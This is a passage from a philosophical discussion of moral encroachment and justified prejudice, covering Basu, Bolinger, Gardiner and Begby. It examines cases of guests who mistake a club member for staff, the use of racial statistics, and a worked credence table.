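They also describe a club whose racist owner had an unexpected change of heart and ended its whites-only membership rule this morning. A visitor who knows the old rule, and has no reason to suspect it has changed, takes the first non-white member for staff. Yesterday he would have known that any non-white person there was staff. His belief seems justified, yet if a belief wronged Franklin, this one wronged the member. Moral encroachment therefore can't guarantee that every belief that wrongs someone is unjustified, and that guarantee was what made it attractive as an answer to Gendler.

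### Whether the wrong lies in the belief

Perhaps the woman who approached Franklin wronged him by ordering him to fetch a coat, rather than by assuming he was staff. Goodsell and Hawthorne test this with Sally, a union organiser from the same marginalised group as most of a club's staff. She assumes that Jim, a member, is an attendant, and introduces herself in the hope of recruiting him. She has the same evidence as the woman and makes the same mistake, but it is far from clear that she has wronged Jim. Basu judges a similar case differently. In her example, a northern visitor counts Franklin as staff while working out how well staffed the club is. Basu thinks the visitor does wrong even though he says nothing. People who don't share that intuition have little reason to accept her first premise.

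Another possibility is that the fault lies in making up one's mind too soon. *Profiling, neutrality, and social equality* argues that the moral failure is deciding not to suspend judgment, and that a main reason to suspend it is to promote social equality. This would explain why profiling seems wrong even when no action follows, while beliefs themselves would still be judged only by evidence. Gardiner is sympathetic to a related idea, that people shouldn't form a belief on weak or purely statistical evidence when better evidence is easy to get. She concedes that the strictest evidentialists can't say this, because they judge a belief only by the evidence a person already has.

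Bolinger can reply that to accept a claim is to close the question, so the failure to look further is part of the attitude she criticises. She also allows people to close the question when they can expect to discover a mistake in time. For example, a guest who wants a drink may assume that a distant man is an attendant and walk towards him if she knows that all attendants wear name badges and that she will see whether he has one before she speaks. Both sides would tell her to check the badge, so here they disagree mostly about whether to call failing to do so an epistemic or a moral fault.

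### True statistics about disadvantage

Gardiner's most practical objection is that a higher threshold could make injustice harder to recognise. Black people are overrepresented in American prisons, and part of the injustice is that a particular Black person is more likely to go to prison than a particular white person. Someone who accepts the group figure but refuses to draw any conclusion about individuals misses how the disparity affects their lives. Base rates can also help people recognise achievements. Few first-generation college students become professors, so one who does has probably overcome obstacles that her colleagues did not face.

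Basu replies that facts can be products of racism even if they aren't racist themselves, and that people should consider where those facts came from. This doesn't require denying the prison figures. She also suggests that moral stakes can lower the threshold for evidence as well as raise it, for instance when a woman reports a sexual assault and there is a history of dismissing such reports. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* examines racial generalisations for which high stakes seem to make a belief easier to justify. But Basu doubts that people can use any general principle to tell when the threshold rises or falls. Without one, they may be tempted to move it to suit the conclusion they prefer.

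Bolinger's account handles this better because she weighs the harm of wrongly failing to accept a claim as well as the harm of wrongly accepting it. A prison reformer who refuses to rely on sound figures about race may leave an injustice in place, which is a reason to rely on them.

True statistics can lead to prejudice when people misunderstand them. Gardiner describes Jessie Munton's example of someone who learns that one racial group commits more violent crime and takes this to be a fact about the group's nature, when it reflects marginalisation. This person expects the difference to persist in circumstances where it would disappear. They need a better explanation of the statistic, and requiring stronger evidence before believing it would not help.

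### Endre Begby on justified prejudice

The statistics discussed so far have been true. In *Prejudice* (2021), Endre Begby considers people whose evidence is misleading, and argues that there are many justified routes to a prejudiced belief. According to McKenna's review of the book, Begby's thesis is that such beliefs are usually or always false, but people may be justified in holding them.

Evidence can support a prejudiced belief through induction or testimony. If the best students in Johnny's mathematics class are all boys, he may reasonably infer that boys are better at mathematics. Cardiff University's *Prejudiced Belief* notes that families, schools and other institutions pass on prejudice, and that what they say is evidence, potentially very strong. A child would learn very little at school if she believed only what she could check. *The Epistemology of Prejudice Acquisition*, a chapter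 of Begby's book, suggests that in some environments prejudiced beliefs may be the ones people should form, in the sense that their evidence supports them best.

A traditional answer, associated with the psychologist Gordon Allport, is that a hasty judgment becomes a prejudice only when someone keeps it despite contrary evidence. Begby thinks keeping it can be justified too. That is plausible for generics, which allow exceptions. A girl who excels at mathematics need not refute Johnny's belief about girls in general. But his justification should weaken as the exceptions accumulate, and he has to consider them together rather than dismiss each one separately.

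Gardiner's objections to moral encroachment also challenge Begby's account. She argues that real prejudices usually involve ordinary errors, such as generalising from a biased sample or reasoning towards a welcome conclusion. A child who generalises from one classroom, for example, is relying on a poor sample of boys and girls. Begby needs only some cases without such errors, and a child surrounded by teachers and relatives who agree may well be one. But this leaves open how many adult prejudices his account excuses.

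Begby regards people who grow up in deeply prejudiced surroundings, with no access to contrary evidence, as victims, and thinks it perverse to blame them for the predictable results. Basu accepts that this has force but argues that the people they misjudge matter too. Canadian schools taught her nothing about the residential schools that took Indigenous children from their families, and she argues that if nobody accepts responsibility for beliefs formed through such miseducation, the wrong to those children continues. Begby can accept some of this, because he denies that moral responsibility for the harm depends on having reasoned badly, so a person who followed her evidence faultlessly could still owe an apology.

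### When the trusted source seems impartial

Begby's argument is stronger when the testimony comes from a source that people have good reason to consider impartial. Suppose one child hears from an uncle that a minority is dishonest, and another reads the same claim in a school textbook. The first child may know that her uncle once lost a job to a member of that minority, which gives her a reason to doubt him. The second child has no such reason to doubt the textbook, which has been right about other subjects. Even if the claim is false, the second child has the better justification for believing it.

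A textbook can be impartial and still be inaccurate about minorities. Once a reader learns that textbooks have been wrong about such groups before, a book's neutral tone should reassure her less.

A source's impartiality also doesn't change what is at stake for the people it describes. On Basu's view, the threshold depends on the background injustice and the risk of wronging someone, and an impartial source reduces neither. On Bolinger's view, an impartial source can supply the wrong kind of evidence. An accurate staff register that lists 50 Black attendants gives a guest only a generalisation about the man in front of her. An honest colleague who points to him and says "he works here" gives her evidence about that man, which may justify acceptance even if the colleague is sometimes mistaken.

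### What a credence of 0.8 permits

Suppose a guest has a credence of 0.8 that a man at the club is an attendant. The table applies the simple version of Bolinger's test to different things she might do, using invented numbers for how bad each mistake would be.

| What she might do | Cost of a mistake, relative to the gain if she is right | Credence needed | Is 0.8 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk over to look for a name badge | Equal | 0.50 | Yes |
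| Ask him where the cloakroom is | 3 times | 0.75 | Yes |
| Hand him her coat check | 10 times | 0.91 | No |
| Order him about rudely | Not relevant | No credence is enough | No |

The last row reflects Goodsell and Hawthorne's point that a guest should be polite to staff, so even knowing that Franklin was an attendant would not have excused rudeness.

An evidentialist can agree with the whole table, because it concerns actions. The disagreement is about whether the guest may also believe outright that the man is staff. If outright belief means no longer considering the possibility that he isn't, this disagreement matters a great deal, because she would treat a probability of 0.8 as 1 and hand him her coat check. It matters much less if outright belief means a tentative opinion that she would drop at the first sign of a mistake, as Gardiner suggests it can.

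The same test is harder to pass for a general claim than for a guess about one stranger, because Bolinger counts the harm from every decision a person is likely to base on the claim before she can expect to discover her mistake. An employer who accepts that people from a certain minority are unreliable may rely on that belief in judging hundreds of applicants. If he rejects everyone from that minority, none of them will work for him, so he may never get the evidence that would prove him wrong.
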